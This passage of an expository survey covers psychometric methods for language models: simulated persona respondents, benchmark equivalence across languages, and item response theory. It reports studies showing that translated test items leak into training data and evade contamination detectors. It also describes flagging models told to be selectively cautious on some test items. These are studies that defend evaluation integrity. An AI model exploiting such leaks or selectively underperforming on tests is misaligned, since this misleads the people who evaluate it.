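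A persona may also change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its other output in the same way. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that demographic personas shifted questionnaire answers in the directions expected for those groups. When the researchers derived psychological profiles from the probabilities that models assigned to generated text, the same personas caused shifts that did not follow human demographic patterns.

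### Personas based on real people

Personas based on real people allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the simulated answers with the real ones. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, used a British survey with 123,828 complete records. They picked 1,000 participants at random and described each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly by demographics such as age, sex, education, occupation and income. They also made 150 personas from short biographies like those in the earlier study. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and 60 items from related scales.

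GPT-4's answers reached an alpha of 0.70 on all 13 scales when it was given the biographies, and they related to one another roughly as expected. With the demographic descriptions, GPT-4's answers reached 0.70 on only four scales and GPT-3.5's on three.

Neither kind of persona reproduced the human factor structure. When GPT-4 played the characters in the biographies, its trait scores correlated with one another much more strongly than people's do, and most neuroticism items were only weakly related to their factor. With the demographic personas, the software could not fit the five-factor model to GPT-4's answers, probably because the traits overlapped too much.

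GPT-3.5's answers with demographic personas matched the human data almost exactly on two of three fit indices. This match was misleading because most of GPT-3.5's factor loadings were below 0.50, and a factor model fits easily when the items hardly correlate.

The simulated trait scores differed from the real person's by an average of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The errors were larger for people who were more neurotic, or less agreeable, conscientious, extraverted or open. With demographic personas, both models tended to give socially desirable answers. That bias alone would produce larger errors for people with less desirable traits, even if the models had learned nothing about individuals.

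These findings are compatible with those of the 18-model study, which Serapio-García also led. That study compared total scores, and its discriminant standard required correlations for the same trait to exceed the average absolute correlation between different traits by only 0.40. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.90 for the same trait and averaged about 0.42 in absolute size between different traits, a gap of 0.48. A model can meet the standard while its traits overlap considerably, and factor analysis is sensitive to that overlap.

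The two studies also used different personas and models. A person's job and income reveal little about how talkative they are, while a biography mentions tastes and habits. Petrov and colleagues did not test Flan-PaLM or GPT-4o, the models that did best in the larger study. Together, the studies suggest that a capable model can give a character similar trait scores on different questionnaires without reproducing the correlations between people's answers to individual items.

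### 263 Lithuanian employees and 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who, in spring 2020, answered 68 items about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. The researchers selected 100 of these employees and gave each model an 11-fact profile of each, including age, education, role and sector. The models answered the items in Lithuanian as that person.

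To compare the simulated answers with those of all 263 employees, the researchers calculated a similarity score from five parts, where a perfect match on a part counts as 1:

similarity = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G

D measures how closely the shares of respondents choosing each rating match on each item. C compares the correlations between all 2,278 pairs of items. R is 1 minus the difference in alpha on the scale of attitudes to change. G compares differences between groups, such as managers and other employees.

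M measures how closely simulated respondents reproduce an indirect effect, in which one variable is related to another through a third. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged (a standardized coefficient of 0.42). Among employees with equal attitudes, the more engaged ones rated their own performance higher (0.39). The indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement is the product of these two coefficients, 0.16. M is 1 if the simulated respondents show the same indirect effect and falls to 0 if theirs differs by 0.5 or more.

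| Source of the answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |
| Statistical baseline | 0.82 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Median model | 0.71 |
| Average of the 37 models' answers | 0.56 |

The statistical baseline is a Gaussian copula, which contains no language model. It takes the frequency of each rating and the correlations between items from the other 163 employees, then draws random answers with the same properties. It uses no information about the 100 people it imitates.

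Unlike the models, the baseline had real answers to learn from. The result therefore suggests that a researcher who already has 163 human respondents would gain little from the best model, but it does not show that the model is useless to a researcher who has none. Which of the two scores higher also depends on the weights. With more weight on indirect effects and group differences, the model scored 0.80 and the baseline 0.70.

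The 0.89 for the real answers is somewhat inflated, because those 100 employees were also among the 263 in the comparison. When the researchers compared 53 employees with the rest, the similarity was only 0.83, though the score is also less precise for such a small group.

Other tests separated models from people much more clearly. The researchers trained software to tell real respondents from simulated ones. Given one of each, the software would pick out the simulated respondent about 99 percent of the time for the median model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

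The models' ratings were less spread out than those of real respondents. A simulated respondent's ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.79 points across items, compared with 1.19 for a real respondent's. The models chose the ends of the scale less often (by 22 percentage points) and the midpoint more often (by 17). The general bias toward agreeing, which is prominent in models without a role, was small here.

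The answers were also too coherent. In people, 33 percent of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart statistically, compared with an average of 67 percent in the models. A simulated employee with a good attitude tended to score well on everything else. Most models were at least as consistent from one run to the next as people are when they retake such questionnaires, so measuring reliability did not reveal these faults.

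The models also exaggerated the indirect effect. It was positive in 36 of the 37 models, but the median was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in people. For seven other paths, the human data showed no clear indirect effect, but four of the seven effects were statistically significant in the models' combined answers. The indirect effect of beliefs about change on work task performance, through feelings about change, was 0.23 in the models and 0.05 in people.

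Some of these human effects may be small rather than absent, since a sample of 263 people has less statistical power than one of 3,673 simulated respondents. But the researchers counted only effects larger than 0.10, and each of the four was more than twice the human estimate.

Such distortions can ruin predictions. A formula based on real employees' attitudes and engagement explained 28 percent of the variance in performance among employees whose data had not been used to create it (R² = 0.28). Formulas based on simulated employees had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting average performance for everyone. Four models matched the human result, but MiniMax M3, which had the highest similarity score, had an R² of −0.24. Simulated ratings averaged about half a point lower than real ones, which may explain part of the failure.

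The models did better when the researchers changed a single fact in a profile. Switching an employee between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Switching gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender differences. The models' main fault was that their answers within each profile varied too little.

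### A trained trait variable instead of a written persona

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, replaced the written persona with five numbers, one for each Big Five trait. For two open models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on that feeds the numbers into the model while its original parameters stay fixed. They trained it on the trait scores of 15,775 people and their answers to 30 items of a 50-item inventory. The add-on learned to adjust the model's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 so that they fit how people with those scores had answered.

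To create a respondent, the researchers drew five trait scores from a distribution with the averages and correlations found in humans. They then drew each rating at random according to the model's probabilities. Always taking the most probable rating would have removed the individual variation that factor analysis depends on.

They compared the factors in simulated and human answers with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

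congruence = Σ(h × s)/√(Σh² × Σs²)

Here h is an item's loading in the human sample and s is its loading in the simulated sample. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in the human sample and 0.8, 0 and 0.6 in the simulated one, the congruence is 0.64. If the simulated loadings are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the congruence is 1, because it depends only on the loadings' relative sizes. By convention, a congruence of 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means the factors are practically the same.

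The table gives the average congruence over five factors for the smaller model, with two halves of the human sample for comparison.

| Respondents | 20 items left out of training | Another inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Model without trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Traits described in the prompt | 0.46–0.50 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Trained trait variable | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

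The trained variable clearly outperformed the prompts, but Milano and Marocco compared the two methods only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Serapio-García and colleagues got their best results from much larger models, so the comparison does not show that prompts would perform as poorly on those models.

The method is also partly circular, as Milano and Marocco acknowledge, because they calculated the trait scores from all 50 items, including the 20 left out of training, and copied the correlations between traits from human respondents. To address this, they also gave the simulated respondents scales for grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, whose relations to the Big Five were not in the training data.

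The resulting correlations with the five traits resembled published ones, with an average match of 0.87, but assuming only that all desirable qualities go together gave 0.82. A regression with all five traits at once was more informative. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit, and extraversion of leadership, in all ten trained versions of the models, as research on people would suggest. The expected trait was the strongest predictor in only six of the ten versions for procrastination and five for self-esteem.

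For grit, the researchers also compared the simulation with 4,029 people who had answered the same items. Grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.54 in the simulation and 0.56 in people, but with openness at 0.37 in the simulation and 0.08 in people. The simulated respondents therefore still scored too uniformly well or badly across traits.

With this method, the researcher chooses the traits in advance, so the scores can measure how well the model translates those traits into answers, but not any personality of the model's own.

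### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated respondents can help screen new questionnaire items. Milano and Marocco suggest using them to flag items that fit poorly with the rest of a scale, then testing the revised items on people. A screening mistake does little harm if the human test follows.

Replacing a human pilot with simulated respondents is risky. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared 1,300 personas with 6,245 adults on 14 items about digital skills. The personas' answers had an alpha of about 0.94, but the personas chose the lowest rating at most 0.3 percent of the time, while people chose it 14 to 22 percent of the time. A researcher who relied on the simulation might have dropped that rating as unnecessary, and the questionnaire would then have worked badly for people with few digital skills. Changing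 the prompt, the order of the ratings or the information about the persona did not fix the problem.

Simulated test takers have a similar weakness on items with right answers. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), they can preserve much of the order of item difficulty, but how much varies widely between tests. On a Brazilian achievement test with 1,031 items, ten models systematically underestimated item difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that models told to act as weak, average or strong students did not consistently perform at those levels. Simulations may help sort items roughly into easy and hard, but they can't replace calibration on students.

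Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also approve of using models in pilot studies to predict the direction of an effect. This use requires more caution than they suggest, because in their own results the models showed clear effects on paths where people showed little or none. A simulation may suggest the direction of a known relationship, but it is weak evidence that a relationship exists.

Prompted models are a poor basis for deciding how many people a study needs. The sample needed to detect a correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. If a researcher expected a correlation of 0.42 and the true value was 0.16, the study would have only about a seventh of the participants it needed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend using a statistical baseline for this purpose, although it requires some human data. Milano and Marocco consider their trained respondents suitable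 for planning sample sizes but have not tested them against the results of real studies.

Using simulated answers to rehearse an analysis is safer, because a researcher can find errors in the software without drawing any conclusion about people. None of these studies supports replacing a human sample. Milano and Marocco, who report the most favorable results, still rule out using simulated respondents to set norms, to make decisions about real individuals or as the only evidence for a hypothesis.

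## Equivalence across languages

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a benchmark's items correctly in English and 65 percent in Swahili. With 250 items, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The model may be less able in Swahili, but faults in the test could produce the same gap.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model is weaker in Swahili | See whether stronger models can solve the same Swahili items |
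| The translation contains errors | Have bilingual readers correct it, then test again |
| The items depend on one culture, and the model recalls its facts better in English | Score culturally neutral items separately |
| The English items leaked | Write new items in both languages and see whether the English score falls |
| The software misreads Swahili answers | Read a sample of the replies it marked wrong |

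Several of these causes can operate at once, so testers also need to know how much of the gap each one explains.

### Misread answers and wrong translations

GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French on the original version of MGSM, a set of 250 translated word problems. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* attributes nearly all of this gap to the test rather than the model.

The software that extracted the answers caused some of the lost points. A French text may give two thousand as "2.000." The software read the full stop as a decimal point and recorded the answer as 2. It also failed to convert Bengali numerals, which some models used in their Bengali answers.

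The professional translations contained errors too. The German version of one problem asked how many girls were in the girl scouts instead of how many were not. Another version changed "every second glass" to "each additional glass," so the discount applied to too many glasses. The researchers looked for such errors in translated problems that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these problems again and checked whether models could then solve them. They also clarified 22 of the English problems.

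| Model and language | Original test (%) | Better extraction (%) | Better extraction and corrected problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 |

The scores on the corrected problems may overstate how well strong models perform, because the researchers kept retranslating or rewording a problem until models could solve it. The gains from better extraction do not have this weakness, and they account for more than half of GPT-5's improvement in French.

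GPT OSS 20B still scored 18 points lower in Swahili than in English after both corrections. GPT-5 solved 98.4 percent of the same Swahili problems, so bad translations can't explain much of that gap. Most of it probably reflects a real weakness in Swahili, although leaked English problems could have contributed.

### Items that become harder or easier in translation

Dhar and colleagues used item response theory to look for individual items that behave differently in translation. They tested 102 language models on MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 on 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, the translated version of MMLU. They fitted item response models with one, two and three item parameters separately for each language. They then compared the estimates of each item's difficulty, discrimination (how sharply it separates strong language models from weak ones) and chance of a correct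 guess.

To measure agreement among all the languages at once, they ranked the items in each language and calculated Kendall's W:

W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of languages and n is the number of items. To get S, the tester adds up each item's ranks across the languages, subtracts the average total from each total, and sums the squared differences. Suppose three items rank 1, 2, 3 in difficulty in both English and French, but 2, 1, 3 in Swahili. The totals are 4, 5 and 9, their average is 6, and S is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. W is then 168/216, or 0.78. It would be 1 if the ranking were the same in all three languages, and 0 if every item had the same total.

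On MGSM, W was 0.54 for difficulty in the one-parameter model and slightly lower in the other two. It was 0.41 for guessing and about 0.18 for discrimination, not far above the 0.09 expected from 11 unrelated rankings. The average correlation between two languages was therefore 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Global MMLU showed the same order.

An item that separates strong and weak models well in English may therefore do so poorly in Swahili. Imprecise estimates explain only part of this difference between languages. When Dhar and colleagues randomly split the models into halves and estimated discrimination in each half for the same language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61.

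This matters to anyone who uses English results to pick a shorter set of items for other languages. On Global MMLU, Dhar and colleagues chose half the items in one language and checked how well they reproduced the full test's ranking of new models in another. The correlation was 0.88 with the one-parameter model, 0.78 with two parameters and 0.73 with three. Choosing items by the models' average accuracy worked as well as the one-parameter model.

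Dhar and colleagues used 63 of the MGSM problems as anchors and tested the other 187 for shifts in difficulty relative to English. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested problems, or about 90, had shifted significantly. The share ranged from 34 percent in the least affected language to 63 percent in Swahili and Telugu.

On Global MMLU, an average of 31.8 percent of items shifted in difficulty between English and the translation. The share was 21 to 27 percent in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69 percent in Swahili. If a model had a 50 percent chance of solving the English version of a shifted item, its chance on the translation was typically about 38 percentage points higher or lower.

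The counts of shifted items may be too high because many of the models are probably related, not independent respondents. That would not explain why Swahili had so many more shifted items than Spanish, since the same models took both versions.

A shifted item can also be well translated. A model that can't interpret the Swahili word for "discount" will fail problems about discounts even if the translation is perfect, and removing those problems would hide a real weakness in the model's Swahili. Extraction errors can look like shifts too, because software that misreads thousands separators fails only on problems whose answers are large numbers.

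Science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than others. In the one-parameter model, W averaged 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for the other subjects of Global MMLU. Dhar and colleagues suggest that facts and reasoning steps in science depend less on language. Yet science, technology and mathematics questions had the largest share of shifted items, 45 percent, while the humanities had the smallest, 24 percent. Both results can be true if science questions vary more in difficulty, because an item can then become much harder without moving far in the ranking. Better rank agreement therefore doesn't remove the need to check individual science items.

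The study's counts come from open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The strongest models solve almost every problem in the corrected MGSM in every language, which leaves little room for its items to shift. Testers would therefore need a harder benchmark to find out whether the largest models show similar shifts.

### American questions in 42 languages

A perfectly translated question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. Singh and colleagues found that 28 percent of a sample of MMLU questions required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and they recorded which cultures and regions were involved. At least three people reviewed each question, and the majority decided how to classify it.

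Of the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5 percent concerned Western culture. South Asian culture was the next largest group, at 4 percent. Of those tagged with a single region, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. Reviewers tagged 68 percent of humanities questions as culture-bound, but only about 3 percent of questions in science, technology and mathematics. They also tagged every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

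Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on the neutral questions and on the culture-bound ones. Compared with the full sample, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the culture-bound ones.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of culture. Neutral questions make up 72 percent of the full sample, so a ranking based on them would resemble the full ranking anyway. The two sets also cover different subjects, with the humanities supplying 56 percent of the culture-bound questions and 10 percent of the neutral ones. Singh and colleagues report that rankings on the culture-bound questions were still less stable in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, which is better evidence because the two sets are the same size.

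In the full set, models scored higher on culture-bound questions than on neutral ones, which included more of the difficult science and medicine. In the balanced version, they scored lower on the culture-bound questions. A more basic problem is that a Swahili score on MMLU partly measures how well a model can discuss the United States in Swahili, while a user in Tanzania may care more about Tanzanian law.

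The quality of the translations varied as well. Singh and colleagues started with Google Translate and had people review some of the results. Professionals edited 38.5 percent of the questions they reviewed in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers edited 17.7 percent in 11 other languages, but they had less time and fewer resources, so the lower figure does not mean those translations were better.

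On culture-bound questions, models generally scored higher with human translations than with machine translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher with machine translations in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suspect that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. Because only one language represents each level of available text, the results are weak evidence for this explanation, but they show that a higher score does not indicate a better translation.

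### Leaks that cross languages

A model that has memorized a benchmark's English items gets an advantage that may not carry over fully to Swahili. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested how far such an advantage carries over from other languages to English. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on test items translated into other languages, then gave them the English test.

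Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8 to 98.0 percent after training on the English items. Training on the Spanish translation instead raised its English score to 80.6 percent. For both models, training on French, Italian or Spanish translations added 15 to 17 points, while Chinese, Japanese or Korean translations added only 2 to 8. A leak of English items would therefore probably help a model most in English, somewhat in Spanish and less in Swahili, although the experiment did not include Swahili or test whether training on English items raises scores in other languages.

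Translation also makes leaks harder to detect. The order test, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled one, flagged only one of the 42 models that Yao and colleagues trained on translations. But it also missed four of the six models trained on the English originals, so translation was not the only reason it failed.

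Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) got similar results with Arabic in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. As they added translated MMLU test items to the training data of four small models, English scores rose in all four, from 57.7 to 69.0 percent for Mistral 7B. A newer version of Min-K% Prob, a method that checks for unusually predictable text, did no better than chance at identifying the leaked items. Some of the gain may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the models without Arabic items received less training.

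Searches for contamination must cover every language in the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes such a search for a model whose training data included both translated questions and their English originals. The search found no overlap between those originals and the English test sets.

The amount of contamination is even harder to compare across languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could pick the original wording of a test item from among versions reworded with synonyms. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. On MGSM, the models picked the original 44.0 percent of the time in English and 29.6 percent in other languages.

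This result may not mean that the English problems leaked more widely, because the quiz did not work equally well in every language. GPT-4.1 wrote the synonym versions, and in some languages with little online text they were almost identical to the originals, so even a model that had memorized an item could hardly tell them apart. The quiz also named the benchmark. When Uppadhyay and colleagues kept 100 English problems the same and changed only this name, recognition changed by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model. New problems written in both languages would be a better test of whether a leak explains the gap.

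### The same questionnaire in eight languages

Translated questionnaires are also difficult to check, because they have no correct answers to compare across languages. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 21 psychological questionnaires, with 777 items and 112 subscales in total, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Microsoft's software translated the questionnaires, and two researchers checked a sample of the translations.

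Models often refuse to answer such items or give neutral replies. Xie and colleagues therefore told them to answer as participants in a psychological assessment, which raised the share of usable answers from 70 to 90 percent. This role also changed the scores somewhat, but the researchers used it throughout the language comparison.

In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English score by 5 to 20.2 percent of the maximum, or about 0.25 to 1 point on a five-point scale. The largest difference was in Arabic, where the models scored higher on basing self-worth on God's love. They also scored as more extraverted in Russian and less optimistic in Japanese. Seven languages and 112 subscales make 784 comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance or to individual mistranslations.

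Xie and colleagues attribute the differences to the cultures reflected in the training text. They say that multilingual people, by contrast, typically answer consistently in all their languages, but they cite no evidence for this.

If a model scores as more religious in Arabic than in another language, the questionnaire may not work equally well in both, or the model may really behave differently in Arabic. The model has the same parameters in both languages, but that doesn't guarantee a single stable trait, because its training text differs between languages and the language of the prompt influences the reply. Adjusting the scores until they match could therefore erase a real difference that matters to users.

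A second, independent translation can help to distinguish the two explanations. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire about economic and social views, in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of the models had been close together. The overall pattern remained when the researchers replaced the official translations with new ones, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording.

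The official translations therefore explain only part of the differences, but a shift measured with a single translation is still a poor estimate of how much a model's views change. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages.

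Response bias is another possible cause, since a model may agree more readily in one language than in another. If its raw ratings rise on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a difference in the trait is probably not the cause. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) uses a related design in six languages, varying both the form of the question and whether its wording is positive or negative.

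*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o showed more stigma toward mental illness in Chinese than in English on six of seven measures, by up to 0.53 points. The most direct way to find out whether this matters outside the questionnaires would be to ask the model for advice about the same patients in both languages and have bilingual raters judge the replies. If the Chinese advice is also more stigmatizing, the scores reflect a real difference, but if the advice is the same, they are misleading, at least for that use.

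Even a perfect translation can't fix a questionnaire that doesn't measure the same thing in different groups of people. Didenko and colleagues cite Sokolov's analysis of Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers matters such as personal freedom and equality. Sokolov found that only the index's part on reproductive choice was equivalent across countries. A difference between a model's Arabic and English scores on the whole index would therefore be hard to interpret.

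### Better translations and native items

Survey researchers have long had to ask the same questions in many languages. They commonly use back-translation, in which a second translator turns, for example, a Swahili version back into English without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two English texts. Back-translation would have caught the error in the German problem about the girl scouts, because the word "not" would have been missing from the second English text.

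Back-translation often misses literal translations that are wrong. The Big Five Inventory describes a person as "depressed, blue." A careless German translator might write "blau," which means drunk when said of a person. A second translator might turn it back into "blue," and the English texts would match. A good second translator can also hide an error by guessing what the first one meant. Models can hide errors in the same way. One German problem in MGSM had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday," but most models inferred the intended day and solved it.

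Team translation addresses this weakness by having people examine the translated text itself. Two translators work independently, then discuss their versions with a reviewer who knows the subject and how questionnaires work. Someone with final responsibility settles disagreements. The team then tests the result on native speakers and records its decisions. The European Social Survey uses a procedure of this kind. It costs much more than machine translation, so a benchmark maker with a small budget might use it for a few hundred items instead of 14,000.

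Researchers can also write items in the target language from the start. This avoids translation errors and lets the writers choose content that matters to speakers of that language. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 datasets and counted each language in a dataset separately. By this count, 36 percent of the material was originally written in the language concerned and 56 percent was translated from English. The study of Lithuanian employees also avoided translation, since people and models answered the same items in Lithuanian.

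Writing items separately in each language makes comparisons between languages harder, because a Swahili test and an English test with different items may differ in difficulty. Benchmark makers could add some carefully translated items to both tests as anchors. They could also write half of these items in Swahili and translate them into English, so that translation errors would not affect only the Swahili test.

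Once enough models have taken the test, its makers can screen the shared items for shifts in difficulty between languages. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the items that shift. Bilingual readers should check each one first. The makers can then correct any wrong translations and drop items that depend on local knowledge the test is not meant to measure. If the readers find nothing wrong with an item, it should stay, because the shift may reflect something the models can do in English but not in Swahili.

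## Item response models as a remedy

A percentage score gives every item the same weight, even if the item is ambiguous or every model can solve it. With item response theory, testers instead fit S-shaped curves to the whole response matrix and estimate each model's ability. They can then give informative items more weight, calculate a standard error for each estimate, spot faulty items and shorten the test.

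### Two models with three right answers

Suppose two models each solve three of five items, and a tester already knows the items' difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many other models.

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Right | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Wrong | Right |
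| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | Wrong | Right |

Software estimates a model's ability as the value that makes its five answers most probable. In the two-parameter model, each right answer adds its item's discrimination to the score, so A scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 points and B scores 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. The estimate is the ability at which a model would score that many points on average, which is 0.5 for A and 2.3 for B.

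B leads because the items differ in discrimination. If all five had a discrimination of 1, both models would get an ability of about 0.6, whatever the items' difficulties, because only the number of right answers would matter. The textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. In the example, failing items 1 and 2 lowers B's estimated ability only slightly because even strong models sometimes fail them, perhaps due to unclear wording. Difficulty matters more when models take different items, since three right answers on five hard items indicate more ability than three on five easy ones.

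The standard error of an ability is:

standard error = 1/√(Σ a²P(1 − P))

Here P is the model's chance of solving each item. The result is about 1.0 for both models, so the gap of 1.8 between them has a standard error of 1.4. Five items are too few to show that B is better.

Brazil's education authority scores its national secondary-school exam with a three-parameter item response model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto applied the official item parameters to language models' answers. This assumes that the items work the same way for language models as for students, an assumption that would need a test of measurement equivalence.

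### Fitting the curves to a table of answers

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted two-parameter models to eight benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Their work illustrates the usual steps:

1. Fill in the table. They collected answers to 5,255 items from up to 192 models and scored each answer 1 or 0.
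2. Drop items that can't distinguish the models, such as those on which all models got the same score. This left 5,067 items.
3. Choose a formula. Equal discriminations fitted worse on all eight benchmarks, and adding a guessing parameter helped on one at most.
4. Fix the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so testers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
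5. Estimate the parameters. Software adjusts them until the observed table is as probable as possible.
6. Restrain extreme estimates. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The researchers therefore added priors, which are assumptions that make extreme values less likely.
7. Check the result on other models. They divided the models into halves, fitted each half separately and compared the results.

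In this check, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half of the models kept 68 percent of that discrimination in the other half when the fit used priors, but only 28 percent when it did not. A tester who picked the best items from the fit without priors would have picked many of them by luck.

The fitted parameters can also expose faulty items. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many items with low discrimination were mislabeled. Low discrimination is a reason to reread an item, but it does not prove a fault, because an item about an unusual subject could also have it.

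An unusual pattern of answers can also reveal something about a model. If the five items in the example had equal discriminations, A's pattern of answers would be about 400 times as probable as B's, whatever their ability, because B failed the easiest items and solved the hardest. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable such a pattern is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for models instructed to be unusually cautious on only some of the test items. It flagged at least 80 percent of them at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models. If 5 of 100 models behaved this way, the statistic would flag about 4 of them and 10 ordinary models, so a flagged model should be examined further before it is judged.

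### Choosing the next item

An easy item reveals little about a strong model, and a hard item reveals little about a weak one. Fisher information measures how much an item would add to the precision of an ability estimate:

information = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is highest when the model has a 50 percent chance of success, and it rises with the square of the item's discrimination. In adaptive testing, software gives the model the most informative item, updates the ability estimate and chooses again. The test stops after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

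With the five items above, the software might start from an ability of 0. Item 4 gives the most information at that level (0.34), because its high discrimination more than makes up for its being slightly too hard. A single right answer would make the most probable ability infinite, so the estimate also relies on the assumption that abilities vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate then rises to 0.8 after a right answer, and the software gives item 5 next, or falls to −0.2 after a wrong answer, and the software gives item 3.

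Hofmann and colleagues tested this method on six models at many points during pre-training. They fitted the curves to the answers of 102 other models, then compared adaptive tests with earlier methods of choosing a small set of items. Rank error is the distance between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the scores changed from one point in training to the next.

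| Items per benchmark | Rank error, earlier method | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, earlier method | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

The best earlier method ranked models almost as well, but adaptive testing gave much steadier scores at every test length. A model's ability changes greatly during pre-training, so a fixed test can't suit every stage. Adaptive testing may have a smaller advantage for finished models of similar strength.

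For several safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten adaptively chosen items to estimate the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 percent. This figure excludes the cost of calibration, which involves collecting the many answers needed to estimate the item parameters. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) estimates that its adaptive method recovers the cost of calibration after roughly 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A company that tests a model weekly during training could therefore save a great deal, but someone comparing five models on a new benchmark would do better to run the whole test.

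### Publishing every answer

Fitting item response curves requires a model's score on each item, which leaderboard averages don't provide. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish the items, the test conditions, the models' replies and the score for each reply. Testers already produce these data when they run a benchmark, but they usually discard them.

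OpenEval is a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each record stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, so other researchers can see the test conditions. Coverage is uneven, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

One analysis of these data examined a deduction task from the bAbI benchmark. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items that the same models tended to solve. These groups almost matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the task measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. The models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, and a total score would have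 hidden this.

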